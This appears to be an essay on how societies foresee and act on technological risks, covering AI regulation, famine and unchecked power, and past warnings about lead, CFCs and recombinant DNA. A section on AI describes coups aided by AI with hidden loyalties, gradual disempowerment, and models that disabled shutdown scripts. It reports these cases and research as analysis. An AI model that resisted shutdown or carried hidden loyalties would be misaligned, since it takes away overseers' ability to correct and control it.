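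Imagining the future does not fully escape the dilemma. Fröhling and colleagues cite a proposal to study new technologies by simulating future societies that use them. The researchers who proposed it think these simulations become informative only at about the fourth of nine stages of development, when a technology has already advanced well beyond its basic principles.

Some parts of AI are easier to control than roads and suburbs. A company can withdraw a model from its own website in minutes. But nobody can recall a model whose files the public has downloaded, and withdrawing a model becomes harder once hospitals or banks rely on it. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct easily and keeping alternatives available.

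#### The EU postpones its rules

The European Union tried to act early. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep records and allow people to oversee the system, among other duties. These systems include those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of medical devices. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, for most of these uses, and a year later for AI built into products that other safety laws already covered.

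An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the two dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

Legislators accepted a cost when it was two years away and postponed it when it was imminent, which looks like the reversal in Jackson and Yariv's theory. But a group can also change its plans because it has learned something. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and a rule is hard to follow when nobody has settled how to measure compliance.

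If the standards arrive by December 2027 and the new dates hold, the delay will look like a reasonable correction. If the EU postpones the duties again for the same reason, present bias will become a more plausible explanation. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, so the EU acted quickly against a harm that already had visible victims while postponing duties meant to prevent other harms.

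Despite the delay, the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, including the most capable ones, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

#### A year behind

In June 2026, Amodei worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that early government action on AI was "at least a year out of step" with the technology. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. The one-year figure is his judgment rather than a measurement.

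Anthropic's CEO proposed that the US government regulate the most capable models somewhat like aircraft. Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

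Amodei also thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he advised against getting ahead of the evidence. About three months later, he was calling for limits on the speed of AI development. A government that had started drafting his June proposals would still have been working on them when he decided they were not enough.

### When waiting is reasonable

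Amodei defends having waited to support detailed AI laws. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but not exactly how these dangers would appear or how to test for them. A detailed law could have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and California and New York passed such laws. The disclosures and reports were meant to provide evidence for more precise rules later.

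A simple calculation shows when such a wait makes sense. Suppose an AI system could cause a harm worth 100 in one of two ways, and nobody yet knows which. A rule against each kind of harm costs 20, so adopting both now costs 40. After a year, everyone will know which rule is needed, and the government can adopt that one alone for 20, but the harm may occur before then.

If the harm has a 10% chance of occurring during the year, the expected cost of waiting is 30 (20 + 0.10 × 100), and waiting is better. If the chance is 30%, the expected cost is 50, and the government should adopt both rules at once. The break-even point is 20%, or 2% for a harm ten times as large.

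Waiting is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is moderate or reversible and the delay will produce useful evidence. A government that waits a year without requiring tests or incident reports may learn little in that time. Disclosure laws are valuable partly because they give governments evidence while they wait.

The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to act. If a law takes three years to pass, a government that waits one year for evidence is exposed to the harm for four. It can shorten this period, for example by drafting rules that take effect only when models reach certain abilities and by training inspectors before it needs them.

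Amodei's company was building more capable models the whole time he thought strict rules were premature, so he had an interest in that conclusion. His reasons still apply to governments with no such interest. The strongest objection to his reasons is that some precautions, such as securing a model's files against theft, would have been useful whatever form the danger took.

### Protecting people who cannot vote yet

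Future generations cannot vote, sue or punish anyone who harms them. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and Nowak tested whether people would protect them anyway. In their intergenerational goods game, five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the players took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, all later groups got nothing.

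When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most players restrained themselves, but a minority took far more than their share. When players instead voted on how much each would take, and everyone received the median vote, they consistently preserved the pool.

Suppose two-thirds of players want to take 10 units and the rest want to take 20. If the five players in a group decide individually, one player taking 20 is enough to destroy the pool, so it survives only 13% of the time ((2/3)⁵). With a median vote, it survives whenever at least three of the five want to take 10, which happens 79% of the time. Voting also reassured players who would hold back only if others did, so more of them had reason to take less.

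Voting worked because most players already cared about the next group. If only a third had cared, the same calculation gives the pool a 21% chance of surviving each vote. The players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, whereas nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI. The vote also had to bind everyone, because when it bound only some members of a group, the others could still take too much, and the pool did not last. A national vote to restrain AI has this weakness, since it does not bind developers in other countries.

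Several countries have created public bodies to speak for future generations:

- **Finland.** Parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. The government sends parliament a report on long-term issues once in each parliamentary term, and the committee responds. It rarely handles bills, so it influences what politicians discuss more than what they enact.
- **Wales.** A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them and review their work. They must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations, but they can reject them.
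- **Hungary.** In 2007 parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could investigate complaints and intervene in court cases about the environment. In 2012 it merged the office into that of the general human rights commissioner, leaving a deputy with less independent power.

It is hard to tell how much these bodies have changed government decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government canceled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed, but the first minister also objected to its cost and the damage it would do to wetlands. It is unclear whether the government would have canceled the road without the commissioner.

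The Hungarian office had strong powers but lasted only a few years in its original form, while the Finnish committee has weak powers and has survived for more than three decades. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but this contrast is what we would expect from present bias. A parliament can easily create a guardian for the future while the drawbacks are distant, but it has more reason to weaken that guardian once the guardian blocks something the current majority wants.

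Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups need ways to commit themselves if they want to avoid such reversals. A constitutional rule or an international treaty is harder to undo than an ordinary law. But nobody can correct a mistaken commitment if it is too strong for any later majority to undo.

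## What unchecked power does to foresight

People saw the dangers of unchecked power centuries before computers existed, and some of them wrote constitutions to guard against it. They mostly feared that rulers would abuse their power. Unchecked power also makes honest mistakes last longer, because it silences or sidelines the people who notice them.

### Abuse and error

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French philosopher Montesquieu wrote that constant experience shows that anyone with power tends to abuse it until he meets a limit. He wanted separate bodies to make laws, carry them out and judge cases, so that each could stop the others. James Madison used the same idea to defend the proposed US Constitution in *Federalist No. 51* (1788). He argued that each branch of government needed both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract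 ambition." In 1887 the British historian Lord Acton criticized a colleague for judging the popes too gently, telling him that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely".

Unchecked power is a problem even when a ruler's motives are perfect. Everyone makes mistakes, and a ruler whom nobody can overrule will continue with a mistake until she notices it herself. Choosing kinder rulers would reduce abuse but would not solve this problem. An AI system that served people as well as it could would have the same problem if nobody could correct it.

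### How a ruler stops hearing the truth

Under unchecked power, an error can outlast its discovery for years. It happens in four steps:

1. Subordinates learn that bad news can cost them their jobs or their lives, so they soften it or keep it to themselves.
2. The ruler hears less about what is going wrong, and cannot tell honest good news from invented good news.
3. Mistakes last longer, and the ruler makes new plans that depend on them.
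4. People who saw the harm coming have no vote, newspaper or court through which to stop it.

Small distortions compound as reports pass up to a ruler. If each of four levels of officials adds 20% to the figure it receives, the ruler reads about twice the true number (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Mistakes also last longer when people are less likely to correct them. A mistake that somebody has a 30% chance of correcting each month lasts a little over three months on average, while one with a 5% chance lasts 20 months.

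In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (1998) observes that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether people really admire him. The Roman emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing, so Greek cities that held music contests sent him all their prizes. He concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Wintrobe infers that dictators have more to fear as they grow more powerful, because frightened subjects hide their discontent.

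*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40% chance that he is popular. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, but they cheer an unpopular one only out of fear. If an unpopular ruler gets cheers 10% of the time, hearing them should raise the ruler's estimate from 40% to 87%. If fear is so widespread that an unpopular ruler gets cheers 80% of the time, cheers should raise the estimate only to 45%.

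In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd in Bucharest that his own party had assembled. He was visibly shocked when people jeered, and he was dead within four days.

However, Gehlbach and colleagues find that Wintrobe's conclusion does not always follow. A very repressive ruler already pays his security forces, so he can send them out at little extra cost whether or not there is a threat. The dilemma is hardest at moderate levels of repression, where sending them out is expensive and cheering is an unreliable sign of support. But this concerns only the ruler's own safety. Having police who can put down an unforeseen revolt does not help him recover a lost harvest.

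### The harvests of the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly and move its peasants into communes. He forced senior colleagues who had urged caution to confess their mistakes, and he promoted enthusiasts. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials then competed to exaggerate their harvests. The record claim for rice in July was about 24 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450, some sixty times China's average yield today.

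Mao and his ministers knew that officials were exaggerating, but not by how much. The vice premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration and still guaranteed a 1958 harvest of at least 375 million tons, but the actual harvest was 200 million tons.

Exaggeration is hard to correct for when people exaggerate by different amounts. Shandong province reported about four times its real harvest, Sichuan twice, and Jilin only 13% more than it harvested. Halving every report would have given the government the right figure for Sichuan, but double the real harvest for Shandong and little more than half for Jilin.

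The false figures shaped policy. Mao worried about what to do with so much grain and proposed planting less, and the sown area fell by about 10% in 1959. The harvest fell by 15% that year, but China exported 4.16 million tons of grain, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died of famine in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

Officials below the central government had access to much of the truth. Xue Muqiao, who had directed the National Bureau of Statistics, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever would please their leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them. Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain to find out what each level of government knew. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much to return to hungry villages. By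 1959 the provinces were returning more grain where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not systematically favor the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

Few officials dared to tell Beijing about the famine. Defense Minister Peng Dehuai criticized the false reports in a letter to Mao in 1959, and Mao purged him. Even Peng's letter did not mention famine. The government had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage, and it controlled the newspapers. Local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. After news of mass deaths in Xinyang prefecture reached Mao in late 1960, he asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they found.

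Historians disagree about how much Mao knew before then. Fan and colleagues infer what the leaders knew from what they did, but leaders who knew about the famine and accepted it might have moved grain in the same way. A few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959, but the leaders told local officials to find solutions and then believed the officials' claims to have done so. The cut in planting is the best evidence that the leaders didn't know, since a government that knew its people were starving would have had little reason to grow less food.

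Misinformation was only one cause of the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation. Unusually, death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They argue that this happened because the government set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. If a region expects to harvest 100 units and owes 40, it expects to keep 60. If it harvests only 70 and still owes 40, it keeps 30, so a 30% fall in the harvest halves its food.

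Meng and colleagues attribute 32% to 43% of the deaths to this system. Their account also gives a reason for caution about the false reports, because blaming local officials suited the central government. Fan and colleagues answer that Beijing had reduced quotas after floods in 1954 and 1956, so it could adjust them when it knew about a bad harvest. The two explanations overlap, since Meng and colleagues think poor communication and political tension helped make the quotas rigid.

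### Famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen thought that China's leaders could continue disastrous policies because they faced no opposition parties or free press. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), Sen claimed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Reporters tell a government where people are going hungry, and elections give it a reason to help them.

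Critics, including the political scientist Olivier Rubin, point to exceptions. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), the famine researcher Alex de Waal compared famines with scores for freedom of expression. The largest famines, such as those in China and North Korea, mostly occurred where people had little freedom to speak. But famines also struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, southern Sudan in 1988, and later Malawi and Niger, all at times of relative freedom.

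The famines in the freer countries he examined each killed fewer than 100,000 people, except for the one in southern Sudan. Malawi's government may have been unable to do much. The hunger in Bihar was well publicized, but the political scientists Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argue that the government did little because the victims were relatively few and had little political influence.

Sen's rule is therefore too strong if it means that publicity always brings help. A free press makes a danger known, but the government must also have the means to respond and something to lose if it doesn't. Free countries also tend to be richer and more peaceful, which would prevent some famines even without a free press. These comparisons support Sen's claim about very large famines, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to the press.

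### How much depends on one leader

If checks correct leaders' mistakes, a change of leader should matter less where checks are strong. This is hard to test because countries often replace leaders in response to the economy. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids the problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths is close to random. It compares economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

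Growth changed more than usual when an autocrat died, but did not change detectably when a democratic leader died. Among autocrats, Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, which would leave the economy about 23% larger after a decade. The effects were strongest where autocrats ruled without political parties or a legislature.

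The deaths did not raise or lower growth on average, because some leaders had been good for the economy and others bad. Unchecked power thus seems to make a country's economy depend more on who the ruler is. Neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted whether growth would improve after the death, so the study doesn't support the idea that power steadily corrupts. But it measured economic growth, and a ruler can commit terrible abuses while the economy grows.

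The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of checks, because autocracies and democracies differ in how they choose and remove leaders. *Leader Value Added* points out that it provides little evidence about individuals. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986, but the country had also been fighting a civil war.

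### Experiments on power and perspective

Power might also impair foresight by making people worse at imagining what others see. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked students to write about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. The students then drew a capital E on their foreheads. About a third of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it faced the right way for them but looked backward to others, compared with about an eighth of those who had recalled being under someone's power.

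The study had fewer than 60 participants, so the difference depended on a handful of people. Another experiment in the same paper found that students who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that a reader would detect sarcasm in a message, even though the reader lacked the information needed to do so. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated that experiment with groups from 20 universities and an online sample and found essentially no effect.

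After the failed replication, these experiments provide little evidence that real power narrows people's view. The failure does not show that real power is harmless, because recalling a powerful moment for a few minutes is very different from ruling a country for twenty years. The case for checks on power does not depend on these experiments, because frightened subordinates will misinform even a ruler who is excellent at seeing other people's perspectives.

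### How AI could remove existing checks

#### Coups with fewer people

Suppose a coup depends on 20 officers and each has a 10% chance of exposing the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 12% (0.9²⁰). If AI systems trained to obey replace 15 of the officers, that chance rises to 59% (0.9⁵). Real officers also watch one another, so one refusal can start a cascade, but the AI systems would not join it.

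*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. The head of a state or company could staff an organization with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that appear to serve everybody, which could then spread through the government and army. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

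Most such plots would probably fail, mainly because the plotters' opponents would have AI too. Several companies build systems of similar ability, so a lead of a few months may not be enough to overpower a state, especially while armies consist mostly of people. This argument is weaker if the plotters already run the government and can deny everyone else access to AI, or if a whole army uses copies of one model, since any hidden loyalty in that model would be in every copy.

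A successful plotter might not keep power for long. As a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust the AI and can't easily have other people keep it under control. A coup by people could therefore make it easier for misaligned AI systems to take power.

#### Losing influence a little at a time

People can lose control without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. About 60% of American national income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies instead, and would lose less by ignoring everyone else. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

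Competition would drive the change, because companies and armies that insist on human decisions may lose to rivals that let AI systems decide. The economy could grow, crime could fall and public services could get faster for a long time, so people would get no warning from the usual measures. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new ones, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

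Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and culture won't necessarily keep each other in check, because influence between them can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also make things worse in another. If governments gave everyone an income from AI profits, people could afford to live, but they would depend on the state much more than the state depended on them.

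Norway is a counterexample. It receives large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Countries that secure voting rights, courts and broad ownership before AI replaces most workers might also remain democracies. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as teachers, soldiers and officials. No country has yet had a government that did not need its citizens' work, so we do not know what would happen there.

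*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. Disempowerment on this scale might cause unrest or economic trouble that interrupts the advance. That would give people another chance to respond, though the interruption could itself be very harmful.

#### Systems that people cannot correct

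An AI system with almost any goal will usually be less likely to achieve it if somebody switches the system off or changes the goal. A sufficiently capable system might therefore prevent people from correcting it, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Its developers could then foresee a disaster in detail and be unable to prevent it.

The evidence so far is ambiguous. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that several OpenAI models sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down, occasionally even after being told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced this to conflicting instructions. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models complied.

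In theory, too, machines need not resist correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain, and disappears if it is certain but wrong. People could also lose the ability to correct systems that never resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labor to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to supervise closely.

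### A forecast about democracies

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. According to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, China and Russia already were. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the other eight would join them. Those eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

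If each of the eight countries independently had a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be about a 25% chance that at least two would and a 6% chance that at least three would. The panel put the chance of at least three at 5%. The outcomes are probably connected, though, because all eight governments would have access to the same surveillance tools. Panelists who expected more authoritarian states mentioned surveillance, censorship and repression.

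The forecast does not show how much of the danger AI would cause. It may also miss part of the danger, since a country could lose many of its checks without falling into the index's lowest category.

### Central control or many checks

Preventing a race between AI developers can conflict with preventing unchecked power. If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, someone must be able to punish cheating. But an authority that can punish every company and country may be too powerful for anyone to check. Madison recognized this difficulty when he wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself.

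The case for central control is easiest to make when one mistake can harm everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. If ten countries each set their own rules for releasing dangerous AI systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting them badly wrong, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. If one system could escape control and spread worldwide, a single authority with the same 10% chance of error would be much safer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if some future technology let small groups cause mass destruction, only very effective policing and global governance might prevent it.

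With the same numbers, separate rules are better if bad rules damage only the country that adopts them. On average, nine of the ten countries adopt good rules, and the tenth can learn from them. A common authority has a 10% chance of imposing its mistake on all ten, which would leave no country to show that another way works better. The authority could also exempt itself from its rules, or use them to stop its critics' AI projects while continuing its own.

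Amodei (2026) expressed some of the same worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January. He doubted that our political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring, and he wanted regulation to be as limited as possible because it can backfire and coerce people who may turn out to be right. By September he was asking governments to help slow AI development, which would require much more central power.

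Having many checks also has a drawback. Suppose a government proposes an emergency measure, such as shutting down a dangerous AI system. Each body that reviews it has a 90% chance of approving a justified measure and a 30% chance of approving an unjustified one, and the bodies decide independently.

| Bodies that must approve | Chance that a justified measure passes | Chance that an unjustified measure passes |
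|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 73% | 3% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

Five bodies with vetoes almost never let an abuse through, but they also block about four in ten justified measures and take longer to decide. Whether to require all five depends on the measure. A week-long shutdown does limited damage even if it is wrongful, so one body might reasonably have the power to order it. Permission to deploy AI throughout an army is much harder to take back and should be subject to more vetoes.

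Newspapers, independent statisticians and evaluators inside AI companies can check power by revealing mistakes, without having to approve each decision in advance. In 1959, China's central government could make decisions very quickly, but nobody could safely tell it that the grain did not exist. A central authority with wide powers but no control over its sources of information would keep much of that speed. Bihar's famine suggests that independent information is not enough, and that people also need a way to punish or replace leaders who ignore published information.

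A time limit is another way to combine speed with control. In emergencies, the Roman Republic appointed a dictator with sweeping powers for at most six months, and for about three centuries the men who held the office gave it up. In the first century BC, Sulla and then Julius Caesar held it without that limit, after winning civil wars with soldiers personally loyal to them. A law that ends an AI authority's emergency powers after six months would likewise depend on people or AI systems refusing to serve that authority once the term is over.

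## Which past warnings about technology were heeded

In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, 13 years after two chemists warned about them. It took 96 years after an equally clear warning to remove lead from car fuel worldwide. Somebody foresaw the harm early in both cases, so the difference in delay must come from what happened after the warnings.

### Leaded petrol

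In the early 1920s, General Motors was looking for a way to prevent engine "knock", which happens when petrol (gasoline) ignites too soon. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead worked. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would linger on busy streets (Needleman and Gee, 2013, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that the company had no experimental data.

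In October 1924, five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made a lead additive for petrol, and 35 others developed severe neurological symptoms. The surgeon general called a conference for the following May. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

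The conference on leaded gasoline lasted less than seven hours. Industry representatives argued that nobody had shown any harm to the public, while several health experts wanted the companies to prove that the fuel was safe. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause poisoning and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, paid for all the research on it.

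Several people had thought of the danger, so the first step held. Pooling broke down, because the companies controlled much of the evidence:

- General Motors paid for a government study of the additive's effects on animals, and the researchers had to submit drafts to Ethyl for approval.
- Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote an unsigned editorial vouching for the fuel's "complete safety" while Ethyl was paying him as a consultant. In a private letter he agreed with colleagues who thought it was dangerous.
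- Midgley had praised alcohol as an anti-knock fuel in 1921. By 1925, he and his employer were saying that nothing but lead would work.
- In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticizing leaded petrol.

The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, also relied on a bad comparison. He found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers, and concluded that such amounts were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, which meant that Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated too.

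Needleman's research on children had helped turn governments against lead, so the history he wrote with Gee is partly a participant's account. Even honest researchers would have struggled to settle the question in 1925. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that methods for measuring small quantities of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting lead in petrol. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the agency argued that the law let it act without irrefutable evidence of harm. Rich countries then began to phase out leaded petrol, but 117 countries were still using it in 2002. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, and cites an estimate that the ban prevents more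 than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

Exxon's scientists had begun warning its executives about global warming by 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 temperature projections from the company's memos and scientific papers, dated 1977 to 2003, with the temperatures that followed.

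On average, the projections predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as projections by academic and government scientists. Ten of the 16 were consistent with the observed warming. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means a perfect match and zero means no better than predicting no change. Models built or run by the company's own scientists averaged 72%. The projections NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

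Exxon's scientists were able to predict the size and timing of global warming because the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat was already well understood. AI forecasters have no comparable theory, and they have rarely predicted both the size and timing of a change.

Managers knew about these results. A 1982 briefing marked as proprietary, which contained one of the projections, circulated widely among them. Yet in 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make "reasonable predictions". Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral about the company's conduct. However, other researchers can repeat their comparison of projections and temperatures.

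ExxonMobil published some of its science. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, and independent scientists were reaching the same conclusions in public. Scientists therefore pooled what they knew fairly well, but joint action broke down. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, yet global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades afterward. ExxonMobil's public doubts probably made agreement harder, though it would have been hard anyway, because every country gains from burning cheap fuel while the whole world shares the damage.

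### The ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. They argued from chemistry, since nobody had yet observed the damage. They told reporters that losing 10% of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

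*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and how a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. But some companies broke with the rest of the industry. SC Johnson began selling CFC-free sprays and advertising against its competitors, and almost every American company had switched by the time the US government banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978. Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and refrigerator makers continued to deny the problem.

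Scientists had warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but even they did not foresee the hole over Antarctica. Research stations there recorded an ozone loss of about 20% in 1981, but none of them published the figures or checked with other stations. Japanese scientists reported the loss in 1984 without recognizing its importance, and British scientists raised the alarm in May 1985. The failure to share measurements delayed the hole's discovery by about four years.

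In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Several things made joint action easier:

- **Few producers.** Nearly all the countries that made large amounts of CFCs signed at the start.
- **Affordable substitutes.** Experts estimated that new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for less than $2 a kilogram. For many sprays, the alternatives were cheaper than CFCs.
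- **Trade restrictions.** Countries that stayed out would lose trade with members, so refusing to join no longer paid.
- **Help for poorer countries.** From 1990, a common fund paid developing countries' extra costs.

The first limits were weak, but governments tightened them repeatedly. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty, and by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the controlled chemicals. Andersen and colleagues may not be impartial, since they include a former head of the treaty's secretariat, but independent measurements also suggest success. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports that the 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992. At its worst, the ozone loss was over 25% below the 1990–2010 average. One year's hole depends partly on the weather, so the long-term trend is better evidence. The WMO warns that the world is losing its ability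 to track that trend, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### The Asilomar conference

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about accidentally creating dangerous new microbes, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. Nobody had fallen ill, and the likelihood of such an accident was unknown.

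About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*, most were American scientists, and 16 were journalists. They agreed to end the pause and match safety precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976, about two years after the first public warning, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules based on these recommendations.

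Every step succeeded, partly because acting together was unusually easy. The people who foresaw the danger were doing the experiments themselves, and a pause of several months did them little harm. Most American researchers depended on government grants that the NIH could withhold, and the biotechnology industry had barely begun.

Critics object that the participants at Asilomar discussed laboratory safety and left out wider social questions, such as whether people should alter human heredity, who would own the technology and whether armies would use it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who recalled that some basic questions were "not confronted at all". *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) reports that attendees at a reunion 25 years later agreed the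 conference had succeeded only because the organizers had deliberately limited it to safety.

The organizers had a good reason to limit the discussion to laboratory precautions, because 150 people can agree on those in a few days but not on the ethics of changing human heredity. But the ethical questions became urgent in 2015, when Chinese researchers reported trying to edit the genes of human embryos. By then many laboratories could do such work.

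Asilomar may also have been a false alarm. The feared outbreaks from ordinary recombinant DNA work did not happen, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. The precautions probably prevented some accidents, but nobody knows how many. Paul Berg, who had helped raise the alarm, faced a public outcry and threats of strict regulation. When a television interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", according to *An Absolute Good?* in Distillations.

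### False alarms

Some warnings were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed people in that decade, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but not on that scale. New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests, and the food supply per person grew. A warning can prevent the disaster it predicts, but that does not explain Ehrlich's error. Plant breeders had started their work long before the book appeared, and he had written that no emergency program could prevent the deaths.

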